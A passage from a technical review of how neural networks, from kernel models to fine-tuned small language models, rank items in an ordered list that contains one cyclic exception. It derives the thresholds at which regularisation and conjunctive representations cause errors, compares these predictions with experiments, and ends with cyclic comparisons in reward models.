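The first network reproduces every result perfectly. The second gets all of them right, but its margins around the loop average only 0.5, and the exception has a larger margin than the ordinary results B > C and C > D. The third has no pair signals, so its outputs are score differences. It gets the exception right and the two ordinary results in the loop wrong.

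The third network also shows that a purely additive representation doesn't always produce a flat loop. Cheng and Lippl say that the loop is flat at both extremes of α and that the rise appears only between them. At α = 1, the loop is always flat because every score is 0. At α = 0, *g* equals 2ρ, so the loop is flat only without regularisation. Equal scores minimise the squared error around the loop, but a penalty on large scores pulls the scores of A and E closer to zero, which slightly increases that error.

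Regularisation therefore has two drawbacks in this task. It weakens the memory of trained pairs, and it makes the ranking resemble that of a more conjunctive network, with lower scores at the top and a loop that rises more steeply relative to them. In the five-item list, any increase in ρ lowers the margin for A > E.

This differs from a related model in which regularisation can help a network learn the rule. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied training sets in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random facts. The network has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the facts. During training, the facts look exactly like label noise, just as an exception looks like noise to a system that only ranks items.

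Farné and colleagues found that, for many kernels, some regularisation improves performance on the rule but worsens recall of the facts. Their new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and a penalty on large weights can stop the random labels from distorting the learned rule. In transitive inference with exceptions, the new pairs are combinations absent from training. The network has to infer them from a chain of single results, and the penalty weakens every link. In both models, regularisation and the choice of kernel, which determines α in Cheng and Lippl's network, control how the learner divides its capacity between the rule and its exceptions.

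## When the memorised cycle distorts the ranking around it

On a plain ordered list, the network infers every new pair correctly for any α below 1 and any finite penalty. Adding an exception removes that guarantee. If α or the penalty is too high, the item just above the loop scores lower than the item just below it, so the network gets that untrained pair wrong. A strong penalty can also make the network reverse neighbouring pairs inside the loop, even though it trained on them and still gets the exception right. Cheng and Lippl map both failures in diagrams. The exact thresholds and margins that follow come from their model's equations, not from measurements of trained networks.

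### The items on either side of the loop

In the nine-item list where item 6 beats item 4, the hardest cross-section pair is 3 against 7. The exception pulls item 3 down and pushes item 7 up, and both started close to the middle. Items 6 to 9 mirror items 4 to 1 and item 5 scores 0, so the balance between each item's wins and losses gives four equations:

- (*g* + 1)*r*(1) − *r*(2) = 1
- (*g* + 2)*r*(2) − *r*(1) − *r*(3) = 0
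- (*g* + 2)*r*(3) − *r*(2) − *r*(4) = 0
- (*g* + 4)*r*(4) − *r*(3) = −1

As before, *g* = 2(α + ρ)/(1 − α). Items 3 and 7 tie when *r*(3) = 0. The last equation then gives *r*(4) = −1/(*g* + 4), the third gives *r*(2) = 1/(*g* + 4), and the second gives *r*(1) = (*g* + 2)/(*g* + 4). Putting these into the first equation leaves

*g*² + 2*g* − 3 = (*g* − 1)(*g* + 3) = 0,

so the tie occurs at *g* = 1. In terms of the original parameters, this is

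3α + 2ρ = 1.

The network wrongly ranks item 7 above item 3 when 3α + 2ρ exceeds 1. Without regularisation, this happens when α exceeds 1/3. The table shows the scores approaching and crossing that limit.

| α (ρ = 0) | *r*(1) | *r*(2) | *r*(3) | *r*(4) | Margin for 1 > 3 | Margin for 3 > 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.147 (ReLU) | 1.162 | 0.562 | 0.157 | −0.194 | 1.005 | 0.314 |
| 0.2 | 0.939 | 0.408 | 0.082 | −0.204 | 0.857 | 0.163 |
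| 1/3 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0 | −0.200 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.085 | −0.021 | −0.170 | 0.383 | −0.043 |
| 0.8 | 0.112 | 0.010 | −0.007 | −0.084 | 0.120 | −0.015 |

A layer of random ReLU units is well within the limit. A layer of step units has an α of exactly 1/3, so it would give items 3 and 7 the same score.

The error affects only one of the nine cross-section pairs, 3 against 7. The next weakest pairs, 2 against 7 and its mirror image 3 against 8, keep a positive margin for every finite *g*. The margin for 3 against 7 never falls below −0.043, so a learner with noisy inputs would be only slightly worse than chance on it. The failure could easily go unnoticed in an average over all nine pairs.

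Inference within each outer section still works for every α below 1 and every finite penalty, because the exception makes the margins there wider than in the plain list. These margins still shrink as α rises.

The memorization leak that Lippl and Stachenfeld described only made answers to new problems too small. Here the exception changes the sign of the answer, so a network can be consistently wrong about a pair even though every result it trained on is correct.

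### Longer sections and longer loops

The same calculation works for other lists with the loop in the middle. The next table gives the first cross-section pair to fail without regularisation, the value of α at which it fails, and that pair's margin in a ReLU network. In the seven-item list, no pair fails at any α below 1, so its row shows the weakest pair instead.

| Items | Exception | Weakest cross-section pair | Fails above α = | Margin in a ReLU network |
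|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 > 3 | 2 against 6 | never | 0.75 |
| 9 | 6 > 4 | 3 against 7 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 11 | 8 > 4 (longer loop) | 3 against 9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 7 > 5 (longer sections) | 4 against 8 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 13 | 8 > 6 (longer sections) | 5 against 9 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Adding two items to the loop hardly changes the limit, but adding one item to each outer section nearly halves it. Cheng and Lippl reported the same contrast in 2025 and 2026. A ReLU network with an α of 0.147 is just within the limit for eleven items with longer sections but exceeds it for thirteen.

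The scores at α = 0.2 show why longer sections are harder. In the plain nine-item list, item 3 scores 0.234, and the exception lowers this by 0.152. With eleven items and the longer sections, the item next to the loop is item 4. It starts at only 0.117, because scores in the middle of a longer list are closer together. The exception still lowers it by 0.138, so it ends at −0.020, below item 8.

With the longer loop, the item next to the loop is farther from the middle and starts with a higher score, 0.246. The exception joins two items that are farther apart, so it contradicts the plain ranking more strongly and lowers the score by 0.176. The higher starting score offsets most of the extra drop, leaving 0.070, compared with 0.082 in the nine-item list.

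For a three-item loop with *k* items on each side, the tie between the two adjacent items occurs when

cosh((*k* − ½)λ) = 4 cosh³(½λ).

If the sections are long, the tie occurs at a small λ, where the right-hand side is close to 4. The product (*k* − ½)λ must then be about 2.06, the number whose hyperbolic cosine is 4. Without regularisation, α is about λ²/2 when λ is small, so the limit is roughly

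α ≈ 2.13/(*k* − ½)².

This gives 0.34, 0.17 and 0.11 for sections of three, four and five items, close to the exact values of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.10. Doubling the length of the sections divides the limit by about four. In a list of 101 items with 49 on each side of the loop, α would have to be below about 0.0009. No nonlinear layer considered so far comes close to that, so a network of this kind would need an almost purely additive representation to rank the items on both sides of the loop correctly.

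In longer lists, the network can misrank more than one pair. With eleven items, an exception of 7 > 5 and α = 0.5, it also ranks item 8 above item 3, by 0.026. The errors stay close to the cycle because scores farther out are larger and the exception changes them less.

### When trained pairs inside the loop reverse

Trained pairs can reverse only with regularisation, which lets the score differences affect their outputs. In the five-item list where D beats B, the margins inside the loop are

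- *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*(B) for B > C, and the same for C > D
- *m* − 2(1 − *m*)*r*(B) for D > B

where *m* = α/(α + ρ). B's score is negative, so the scores reduce the margins of the two neighbouring pairs and increase the margin of the exception. If memory is too weak to compensate, the neighbouring pairs reverse, but the exception can't.

With α = 0.05 and ρ = 1, *g* is 2.21 and *m* is 0.048. B's score is −2.21/18.94 = −0.117. The margin for B > C is 0.048 − 0.952 × 0.117 = −0.064. The margin for D > B is 0.048 + 0.952 × 0.233 = 0.270. Raising α to 0.2 at the same ρ strengthens the memory enough to correct B > C.

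| α (ρ = 1) | *m* | A > B | B > C and C > D | D > B | A > E (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The more conjunctive network gets all five trained results right, but its margin on the new pair, A > E, is smaller.

The network retains the one result that contradicts the order, but not two that agree with it, because of similarities between the trained pairs. The input (B, C), whose label is +1, shares an item in the same position with three other training inputs: (B, A), (B, D) and (D, C). All three have the label −1, because B loses to A and D, and D loses to C, so they push the output for (B, C) in the wrong direction. The exception, (D, B), overlaps with four inputs. Two have the label +1 and two have −1, so their effects cancel.

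When the penalty is very strong, these overlaps almost completely determine the signs of the trained outputs. After subtracting the baseline, each of the three inputs that overlap with (B, C) is (1 − α)/2 times as similar to (B, C) as (B, C) is to itself. Together they outweigh the correct label when 3(1 − α)/2 > 1, so any α below 1/3 leads to an error if the penalty is strong enough.

The error begins when α/ρ falls below the size of B's score. In the five-item list this happens at about ρ = 0.45 for α = 0.05, ρ = 1.39 for a ReLU layer and ρ = 2.39 for α = 0.2. If α is 1/3 or more, no penalty reverses these pairs.

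A pure cycle avoids these errors because its items all have the same score, so the ranking can't conflict with the memorised cycle. The ranking around a cycle makes the cycle harder to remember.

### The range of α that avoids both errors

α must be low enough for correct inference across the loop and high enough for correct memory under regularisation. The limits below are for the standard nine-item list.

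| ρ | Loop pairs are correct if α is above | 3 > 7 is correct if α is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.267 |
| 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.062 | 0.133 |
| 0.385 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | no value works |

The two limits meet at α = 1/13 and ρ = 5/13. At any higher penalty ρ, no representation orders both kinds of pair correctly. As the penalty on a given network increases, α determines which error appears first. With α = 0.05, the loop's neighbouring pairs reverse at ρ = 0.24, and item 7 overtakes item 3 at ρ = 0.425. In a ReLU network, item 7 overtakes item 3 first, at ρ = 0.28, and the trained pairs stay correct until ρ reaches 0.94.

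The last row shows that even an additive network can misorder items across the loop. At α = 0 the condition 3α + 2ρ > 1 becomes ρ > 1/2, so a network with no pair memory puts item 7 above item 3 when its ranking is penalised this heavily. Cheng and Lippl's statement that an additive representation generalises across sections therefore holds only when regularisation is weak enough.

Without regularisation, the two requirements do not conflict. Any α above 0 gives perfect memory of the trained results, and a smaller α gives larger margins on the untrained pairs. Cheng and Lippl compare this with benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy training labels exactly without getting worse on new data. In their model, an almost additive network can also memorise an exception harmlessly, but only if it has no explicit regularisation. A very small α makes training take longer, because pair memory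 then grows slowly under gradient descent. A network that stops training early could still have the loop's neighbouring pairs wrong.

### Why a usually helpful penalty does harm

Regularisation normally helps a model deal with new data. Language-model developers often use a form called weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each training step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied its strength in a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B. The gap between the loss on training and held-out text narrowed steadily as weight decay increased, which indicates less overfitting.

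That result concerns held-out text, but weight decay can also help when the test data differ systematically from the training data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines small transformers that can fit their training data with several rules. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer models learned a rule based on the first symbol of the input and were right only about 55% of the time on data outside the training distribution. With weight decay, every one-layer model instead learned a rule based on equal counts of symbols. The researchers suggest that weight decay removed leftover features that were harmless on familiar data but caused errors elsewhere.

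In Cheng and Lippl's network, the pair signals are zero for every untrained pair, so removing them doesn't directly improve answers on new pairs. Penalising the pair signals also distorts the ranking, because the network can leave part of a conflicting result as error instead of storing all of it in a pair signal. The scores then rise more steeply through the loop, relative to their size.

With α = 0.147, raising ρ from 0 to 0.28 reduces the margin for the new pair 3 against 7 from 0.31 to zero in the nine-item list. In the eleven-item list with longer sections, a ρ of only 0.03 is enough, because the network was already close to its limit. Cheng and Lippl conclude that this penalty, which usually helps on data resembling the training set, is counterproductive for these new combinations and can cause systematic errors. They also found both kinds of error in fine-tuned language models.

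Other kinds of regularisation may behave differently, because the derivation assumes a fixed hidden layer and a penalty on the squared readout weights. Lippl and colleagues found that networks that learn their own hidden representation can generalise poorly even on a plain list, so a threshold in α and ρ may not describe them.

### Two definitions of success

In their 2025 abstract, Cheng and Lippl reported that a seven-item list needs an α below 0.3. Their items were A to G, with the exception E > C. This seems to contradict the table of list lengths, where cross-section inference never fails for seven items. The scores for that list, derived from the same model, are

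- *r*(A) = (*g*² + 6*g* + 6)/*M*
- *r*(B) = 3/*M*
- *r*(C) = −*g*(*g* + 3)/*M*

where *M* = *g*³ + 7*g*² + 12*g* + 3. D scores 0, and E, F and G have the scores of C, B and A with the signs reversed. The margin for B against F is 6/*M*, which is positive for every finite *g*. A scores even higher than B, so all four cross-section pairs are always correct.

The pair B against E, where E is inside the loop, does not appear in training. Its margin is (3 − 3*g* − *g*²)/*M*, which becomes negative when *g* exceeds (√21 − 3)/2, or about 0.791. Without regularisation, this threshold corresponds to α = 0.283. The mirror-image pair, C against F, fails at the same threshold, and no other untrained pair fails.

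The 2025 figure came from numerical simulations used to find the first pair to fail as α increased, which Cheng and Lippl called the critical pair. A limit of 0.283 fits their figure of 0.3, so the abstract appears to have counted pairs with one item inside the loop. The 2026 paper sets no expected answer for those pairs. The model's predictions for B against E are the same under both definitions, but a win for E counts as an error only under the earlier one.

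The choice of definition affects whether an ordinary network passes the standard nine-item task. The corresponding pair in that task is items 3 and 6, and a network ranks them in the wrong order when α is above 0.131. A ReLU network has an α of 0.147, so it gives item 3 a score of 0.157 and item 6 a score of 0.194. It passes under the 2026 definition, because it still ranks item 3 above item 7, but fails under the 2025 definition.

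### Should an outside item beat every item in the loop?

One argument for expecting B to beat E is that the loop should be no larger than the training results require. In those results, C, D and E form a loop. If E also beat B, then B > C > D > E > B would be a second loop, and the exception would have spread to B, which is outside the original loop. This kind of spread happens in the ReLU network with nine items. It ranks item 6 above item 3 and item 7 above item 4, so the original loop of items 4, 5 and 6 grows to include items 3 and 7. By this argument, the 2025 definition is the stricter test of whether the network confines the exception to the original loop.

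The chain of results also favours B over E, since it leads from B through C and D to E, and no chain leads back from E to B. But transitivity fails in the part of that chain from C to E, because E beats C. The chain from B to F includes the same part, so it isn't completely reliable either. Unlike F, though, E has a known win over an item above it, and that win over C is a reason to suspect that E might also beat B.

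The poker loop that Bartholdi and Mikhailov described shows how this can happen. Let C be a pair of twos, D the king and two of clubs, and E the jack and ten of clubs. As in the list, C beats D, D beats E and E beats C. Suppose B is a pair of threes, which beats C. E beats C by making higher pairs, straights and flushes, and most of those hands would also beat a pair of threes, so E may be the favourite against B as well. If B is a pair of aces instead, it beats all three hands in the loop.

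The trained results, B > C, C > D, D > E and E > C, don't settle whether B is only a slightly better version of C or is stronger than the whole loop. When the task specifies nothing beyond these results, it is reasonable to leave the pair B and E unscored. Where the true winner is known, as in poker, researchers can score the pair against the actual odds.

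## Tests in trained neural networks

The thresholds for α and ρ apply to a network with a fixed hidden layer and items with no prior meaning. To test whether practical models make the same errors, Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned four pretrained language models on lists of sports teams and poker hands. The models made errors largely where the theory predicts, but the experiment compared only their answers, not the computations behind them. Other researchers have trained networks that learn their own features, with mixed results, but none of those experiments used an ordered list with an exception.

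### How the fine-tuning experiment worked

Cheng and Lippl used Meta's Llama 3.2 with one and three billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with two and four billion, which are all small models by current standards. Each training text asked whether one competitor would beat another, and the model learned to answer Yes or No. Two solved examples about other competitors came first, to show the format. There were four kinds of content:

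- invented teams, such as the Boise Noise and the Biloxi Shrimp, about which a model should have few expectations
- real baseball teams, in case the invented names confused the models
- poker hands, with the true favourite in each trained pair as the winner
- poker hands with the results reversed, so that the weaker hand wins

The favourite in each trained poker pair had a 51% to 60% chance of winning. For plain lists, Cheng and Lippl also checked that the true odds put every pair in the same order. For lists with an exception, they checked only the training pairs.

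The experiments combined each kind of content with four list structures: a plain list of nine items, the standard nine-item list where item 6 beats item 4, an eleven-item list with longer outer sections (7 beats 5), and an eleven-item list with a longer loop (8 beats 4). Each of the 16 tasks had 100 random data sets for teams or 50 for poker. The experiments used three training methods.

| Method | What training changes | Models | Passes through the data |
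|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | Llama 1B, Qwen 2B | 100 |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | small additions to the weight matrices | all four | 10 |
| Linear probe | only the output layer | all four | 50 |

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix fixed, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to the original. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank of 32 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Cheng and Lippl tried ranks from 4 to 64 and used 32 by default.

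The linear probe is the closest to the theory. A language model turns the text so far into a list of features *h*, and its preference for Yes over No is

*f* = (*w*(Yes) − *w*(No)) · *h*.

Training the probe changes only the weights *w*, so it fits a readout to fixed features, as in the kernel model. But the probe uses logistic loss instead of squared error, and its penalty grows as the weights move away from their original values. A very strong penalty therefore restores the pretrained model's answers, whereas in the theory it shrinks the output to zero.

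The model is correct on a pair if it gives the right answer the higher probability, and the accuracy for that pair is the share of data sets in which the model is correct. Accuracy below 50% corresponds to a negative margin in the theory. A model that has learned nothing is right about half the time, so an accuracy well below 50% means that the model has learned the wrong order. If each data set gives one independent answer, chance can move the accuracy by about 10 percentage points in either direction with 100 data sets, and by about 14 with 50.

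### Results on plain lists

Cheng and Lippl first checked that the models could infer an order that had no exception. They analyzed new pairs containing the first or last item separately, because those are easier to answer without inferring an order. With full fine-tuning and the linear probe, the models were broadly above chance on the remaining new pairs. For teams, accuracy was higher for items farther apart and for items near the ends of the list, as it is in people and animals.

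LoRA produced smaller gains and worked particularly badly for the smallest Llama model. Accuracy did not fall below chance at any LoRA rank or with any penalty on the linear probe. This fits the theory, in which a plain list never produces a reversed answer when α is below 1.

### Results on lists with an exception

After training on the standard nine-item list with an exception, the models were reliably correct on new pairs within each outer section. Their accuracy on pairs that spanned sections varied much more, and some models were systematically wrong on some pairs. Their memory for the three results in the loop was also inconsistent.

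The next table compares the models' answers with the theory and with a much simpler rule, which subtracts each item's losses from its wins in the training set. Item 4 has a total of −1 because it beats item 5 and loses to items 3 and 6. Item 6 has a total of +1, and items 3, 5 and 7 have 0.

| Pair | Winner in the task | Wins minus losses | Theory with a strong penalty | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
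| 4 and 5, 5 and 6 (trained) | 4, 5 | wrong | can reverse | less accurate than on 6 and 4, sometimes below chance |
| 6 and 4 (trained) | 6 | right | stays correct | never below chance |
| 1 and 3 (new) | 1 | right | stays correct | never below chance |
| 3 and 7 (new) | 3 | tie | can reverse | sometimes below chance |

The difference between the three loop pairs appeared in every model and with every kind of content, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in a few data sets. But counting wins and losses predicts the same difference, so this result alone can't show that a model has learned the ranking in the theorem.

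Success within sections is also easier than it looks. In the nine-item list, the only new within-section pairs are 1 against 3 and 7 against 9, and each includes the first or last item in the list. A model could get both right without relating the other items to each other. The list with longer sections is a stricter test because it adds pairs such as 2 against 4, where both items have one win and one loss.

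The errors on 3 against 7 are stronger evidence for the theory. Both items have one win and one loss, so counting wins and losses can't separate them. To prefer item 7, a learner also has to take account of their opponents. Item 3's only win is over item 4, which the exception has weakened, and item 7's only loss is to item 6, which the exception has strengthened. The ranking scores in the theory spread the effect of the exception in the same way.

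### The effect of the penalty

Cheng and Lippl varied the penalty on the linear probe. In their main example, the four-billion-parameter Qwen model with invented teams, a stronger penalty lowered accuracy on 4 against 5 and 5 against 6 much faster than on 6 against 4. With a strong enough penalty, the model became systematically wrong on the new pair 3 against 7. Its accuracy on 1 against 3 also fell, but never below chance.

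The other models and kinds of content generally followed the same trends, though accuracy across sections fell below chance only in some cases. Cheng and Lippl note that the agreement on the penalty's effect may not be very surprising, since the linear probe closely resembles their kernel model. The agreement still shows that the prediction holds with a different loss function and with features from real text, whose similarities need not be limited to three values.

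The experiment tests the direction of these effects, not the thresholds. The theory's ρ depends on the penalty and on how similar the features for different pairs are. Cheng and Lippl did not measure these similarities, or α, in the language models, so we cannot tell from the results whether 3 against 7 reversed at the predicted point.

Full fine-tuning had almost no explicit penalty. Its optimiser used a weight decay of 0.01, but this is multiplied by the learning rate, so each step shrank the weights by only one or two parts in 100 million. In the theory, a network with any pair memory and no penalty eventually learns every trained result. If a fully fine-tuned model gets a loop pair wrong, weight decay is a less likely cause than stopping training before the pair memory was strong enough.

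### Longer lists

Cheng and Lippl then used full fine-tuning to compare the two eleven-item lists. Adding an item to each outer section lowered performance more than adding two items to the loop, as the theory predicts.

The predicted difference appears even in averages that include the easy pairs. With α = 0.2 and no regularisation, the average cross-section margin is 0.95 in the nine-item list, 0.94 with the longer loop and 0.79 with the longer sections. The average for the longer sections covers 16 pairs, and the other two cover nine each.

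For the nine-item list, the same calculation gives an average margin of 0.95 across sections and 0.86 within them, yet the language models were substantially less accurate across sections. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the very wide margin for 1 against 9 can't make up for the narrow margin for 3 against 7. The language models may also behave like kernel models with a higher α or a stronger penalty, for which the average margin is smaller across sections than within them. Measuring α would help to distinguish these explanations.

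### What the theory misses

LoRA rank does not act like the penalty in the theory, although both are meant to limit how much fine-tuning changes a model. If a low rank worked like a strong penalty, it should have made the loop harder to remember. But on the three loop pairs, the effect of rank was inconsistent, and accuracy was often better at lower ranks. On plain lists, ranks of 16 or 32 tended to work best.

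One possible reason is that rank limits the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not the size of the change, so even a rank-1 change can be large. The LoRA models were also trained for only 10 passes through the data, and Cheng and Lippl suggest that longer training or better settings might have improved their results on plain lists. Despite their lower accuracy, the LoRA models showed the same broad differences between pairs as models trained with the other methods.

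The theory also leaves out prior knowledge, treating all items as equally similar before training. On plain lists, the models usually did better with real poker results than with reversed ones, but the smallest Llama model did better with the reversed ones. Full fine-tuning also changed which poker pairs were easiest. The models were better at comparing the weaker hands, whether those hands won or lost in the task. Cheng and Lippl tentatively attribute this to the models' prior knowledge of poker. With the linear probe, poker produced the usual advantages for items far apart in the ranking and items near its ends.

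Russin and colleagues studied a related conflict between stored knowledge and new information. They trained transformers on data in which one order was very common, then supplied a reversed order in the input text. The networks mostly followed the old order when they answered immediately, but increasingly followed the new one when they could first reason through the supplied relations. Items farther apart in the order required more reasoning steps.

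On lists with an exception, Cheng and Lippl found no consistent advantage for real poker over reversed poker. Their choice of hands may have contributed. The true odds match every expected answer in the plain lists, but in the lists with an exception they are guaranteed to match only the trained results. Knowing poker could therefore lead a model away from the expected answer on some new pairs.

The language models in this experiment answered Yes or No immediately. A model that had all the trained results in its prompt and could reason step by step might do better at comparing items 3 and 7, because a chain of wins leads from 3 to 7 and none leads back. It would be using a different procedure from the one the theory describes.

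### Networks that learn their own features

The kernel account assumes that training barely changes the hidden representation. Full fine-tuning tests this assumption only weakly, because a pretrained model's representation may change little when the learning rate is very low. The representation can change much more in networks trained from random weights, particularly if the weights start small or the layers are narrow. Researchers call training that substantially changes the representation the rich, or feature-learning, regime.

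Lippl and colleagues found in 2024 that networks in the rich regime generalise poorly and behave anomalously even on a plain list. This was unexpected, since learning features improves generalisation on many other tasks. It happens because training keeps different weights small in the two regimes. In the kernel model, it keeps the readout weights small, and the best solution includes a ranking. In the rich regime, it minimises a measure of the hidden weights, which leads to what Lippl and colleagues call a local encoding that isn't transitive.

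The clock arithmetic from the proof of the ranking limit gives a simple example of an encoding that works only locally. If the items of a long list have the codes 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 0 beats 1, 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 0, then every item beats the one just below it, so all the training pairs are correct. But the third item beats the first, and the first ties with the fourth. The networks in the rich regime may not have learned this encoding, but it shows why perfect accuracy on neighbouring pairs doesn't guarantee a ranking.

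Learning features does not always cause this failure. Kay and colleagues trained their recurrent networks under five levels of constraint. The table shows how many of the 200 networks of each type got every new pair right.

| Weights trained | Highest constraint | High | Intermediate | Low | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and recurrent | 200 | 200 | 198 | 192 | 162 |
| Recurrent only | 200 | 181 | 165 | 110 | 65 |

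Training more of the weights helped in every condition except the first, where both kinds of network were already perfect. The highest and high conditions differ only in their penalties on weights and activity, and the stronger penalties raised the count from 181 to 200 when only the recurrent weights were trainable. In the kernel model, a penalty can only shrink the margins for a plain list.

Networks generalised least often when they had no penalty and started with the strongest weights. Strong initial weights usually keep a network close to the kernel account, so these failures are not simply the ones that Lippl and colleagues found in the rich regime. Kay and colleagues also trained 100 ordinary feedforward networks with a hidden layer, and all of them ranked the items correctly. Whether a network infers an order therefore depends on its architecture and starting weights as well as on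 whether it learns features.

### Agreement with the kernel account on other tasks

Lippl and Stachenfeld found that networks matched the kernel account more closely on tasks that don't involve rankings. They trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on pairs of small photographs. They trained every layer with backpropagation.

One task was the addition task with images in place of numbers. The memorization leak should make the answers to new sums too small by a constant factor. If *p* is the number of values that appear in training with every possible partner, the factor is

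*p*(1 − α)/(2α + *p*(1 − α)).

With α = 0.2, this gives two thirds for one such value, as in the earlier example, and 0.86 for three. The trained networks did give answers that were too small by a roughly constant factor. Larger training sets brought the factor closer to 1, and so did moving the two images apart, which makes the representation less conjunctive. The effect of distance was much weaker in vision transformers. In theory, it also shouldn't matter whether the new sums lie inside or outside the range of the training examples, and this was true with one exception.

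The second task had a context signal and two features. The first feature determined the correct category in context 1, and the second determined it in context 2. The hardest version left out every combination in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. Of the remaining combinations, two thirds belonged to category 1 in context 1, and two thirds belonged to category 2 in context 2.

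A network could therefore get most of the training examples right from the context alone and memorise the rest. This shortcut always gives the wrong answer on the omitted combinations. The trained networks did worse than chance on those combinations, as the kernel theory predicted, but better than chance in two versions that omitted fewer.

A network can fit all its training data and still make systematic errors on new combinations, as with the exception in an ordered list. The result shows that the kernel account can describe networks even when all their layers are trainable. It doesn't show what those networks would do with a ranking and a cycle, because Lippl and Stachenfeld's two tasks have consistent rules without exceptions.

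### Transformers that learn in their weights or from context

A transformer can store an order in its weights during training or read the relations from its input each time. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts and colleagues compared these two methods using small two-layer networks and lists of seven images.

To test learning in the weights, the researchers kept the order fixed and trained the network only on neighbouring pairs. This is the network that inferred the order and did better on items further apart. It also did better on items at the ends of the list. Unlike the kernel model, however, it showed no clear advantage for the pairs it had trained on. Under the theory, that would suggest a very low α. A network with an α of exactly 0 can't store an exception, so it would be useful to test whether this transformer could learn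 one.

To test learning from context, they drew a new order for every training sequence. The input contained all the neighbouring pairs with their answers, followed by a question about one of those pairs. After about 12,000 training steps, the network suddenly became accurate, but it did not infer the order. It scored above chance only on trained pairs and on new pairs that included an end item.

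The network had learned to find the same pair earlier in its input and copy the answer. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select information from other positions, linked each answer to the pair before it. Others found the matching pair and retrieved its answer. This procedure is close to the lookup table at α = 1. It could copy an exception as easily as any other result, but would have nothing to copy for a new pair.

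The network inferred the order from context after either of two changes to its training. In the first, the questions also included pairs that were not neighbours, and the network learned to infer the order but did no better on items that were further apart. In the second, the network was trained instead to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. It then inferred orders without any training on the ranking task, and did better on items that were further apart. Linear regression favours adding up a contribution from each item, which is how the kernel model forms its ranking.

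Geerts and colleagues also asked seven large language models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle. All but the smallest, a Gemma model with one billion parameters, answered better with the number line. The advantage was greatest when the order in the prompt contradicted real-world knowledge. Every list had a consistent order, so the result doesn't show how a model would handle a list that is mostly ordered but contains a cycle.

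More recent experiments have also used relations without cycles. *AutoHebb* (2026), which studies networks that modify themselves, uses the standard task: networks train on neighbouring pairs and are tested on all pairs. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) arranges symbols in separate branches, so some pairs are unrelated, but each branch runs in one direction. As of December 2026, Cheng and Lippl's fine-tuning experiment appears to be the only one that tests trained neural networks on an ordered list with an exception.

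### Looking for ranking scores and pair signals inside a model

A language model could give the answers that the theory predicts without containing separate signals for the ranking and for pairs. If there is an output for every pair of items, and each output changes sign when the two items swap places, researchers can always split the outputs into score differences and a remainder for each pair, whatever process produced them. Fitting scores and pair signals to a model's answers therefore describes its behaviour but doesn't show which signals the model contains.

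The two signals don't correspond to separate groups of hidden units even in the kernel model, so failing to find a unit in a language model that is dedicated to a particular pair would not be evidence against the theory.

Geerts and colleagues examined the internal activations of their transformers. In the network that stored the order in its weights, the main direction of variation in the last hidden layer accounted for about 41% of the variance and arranged the pairs by how far apart the two items ranked and which ranked higher. This is evidence of an internal ranking, but only a correlation, because they didn't alter that direction to see whether the answers changed.

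They did intervene in the network that copied answers from its input. Removing one attention head greatly reduced its accuracy, while removing any other head had little effect. When they kept only that head and one other, accuracy depended on how strongly the second head attended to the matching answer. Russin and colleagues also used interventions and found that comparing stored ranks depends on the geometry of the representation, whereas reasoning over relations in the input depends on selective attention. These experiments distinguish two ways of inferring an order, but they don't distinguish a ranking from the memory of an exception.

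The linear probe would be a good place to look for that second distinction because its features stay fixed. Researchers could measure the similarities between the features for all pairs, calculate α from them and compare the probe's answers with the theory's predictions. They could also split each pair's features into a sum of contributions from the two items and a remainder specific to the pair.

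If the theory is right, removing the remainder should leave the answer on 3 against 7 almost unchanged. The probe should still get 6 against 4 right, because the scores rise through the loop, but get 4 against 5 and 5 against 6 wrong. Removing the additive part instead should preserve the trained results in the loop and reduce accuracy on new pairs to chance. Cheng and Lippl report no such experiment, so their results support the theory's account of which errors occur more strongly than its account of how a language model produces them.

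## Cyclic components shared across items in reward models

Cheng and Lippl's network stores a cycle as a separate signal for each trained pair, and these signals are zero for every new pair. Another design represents each item as a vector, a short list of numbers, and calculates the cyclic part of any comparison from the two items' vectors. Researchers have built this design into reward models, which developers use to train language models to write answers that people are likely to choose.

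### Rock, paper, scissors in a plane

Suppose the first item has the vector (*a*, *b*) and the second has (*c*, *d*). The first item's score against the second is

*s* = *ad* − *bc*.

A positive score means that the first item wins. Swapping the items flips the sign, giving *cb* − *da*, so the score is skew-symmetric. The score equals the product of the two vectors' lengths times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first vector to the second. Each item therefore beats the items less than 180° anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than 180° clockwise.

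Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120° apart, reproduce rock, paper, scissors.

| Item | Angle | Vector | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | (1, 0) | scissors |
| Scissors | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) | paper |
| Paper | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) | rock |

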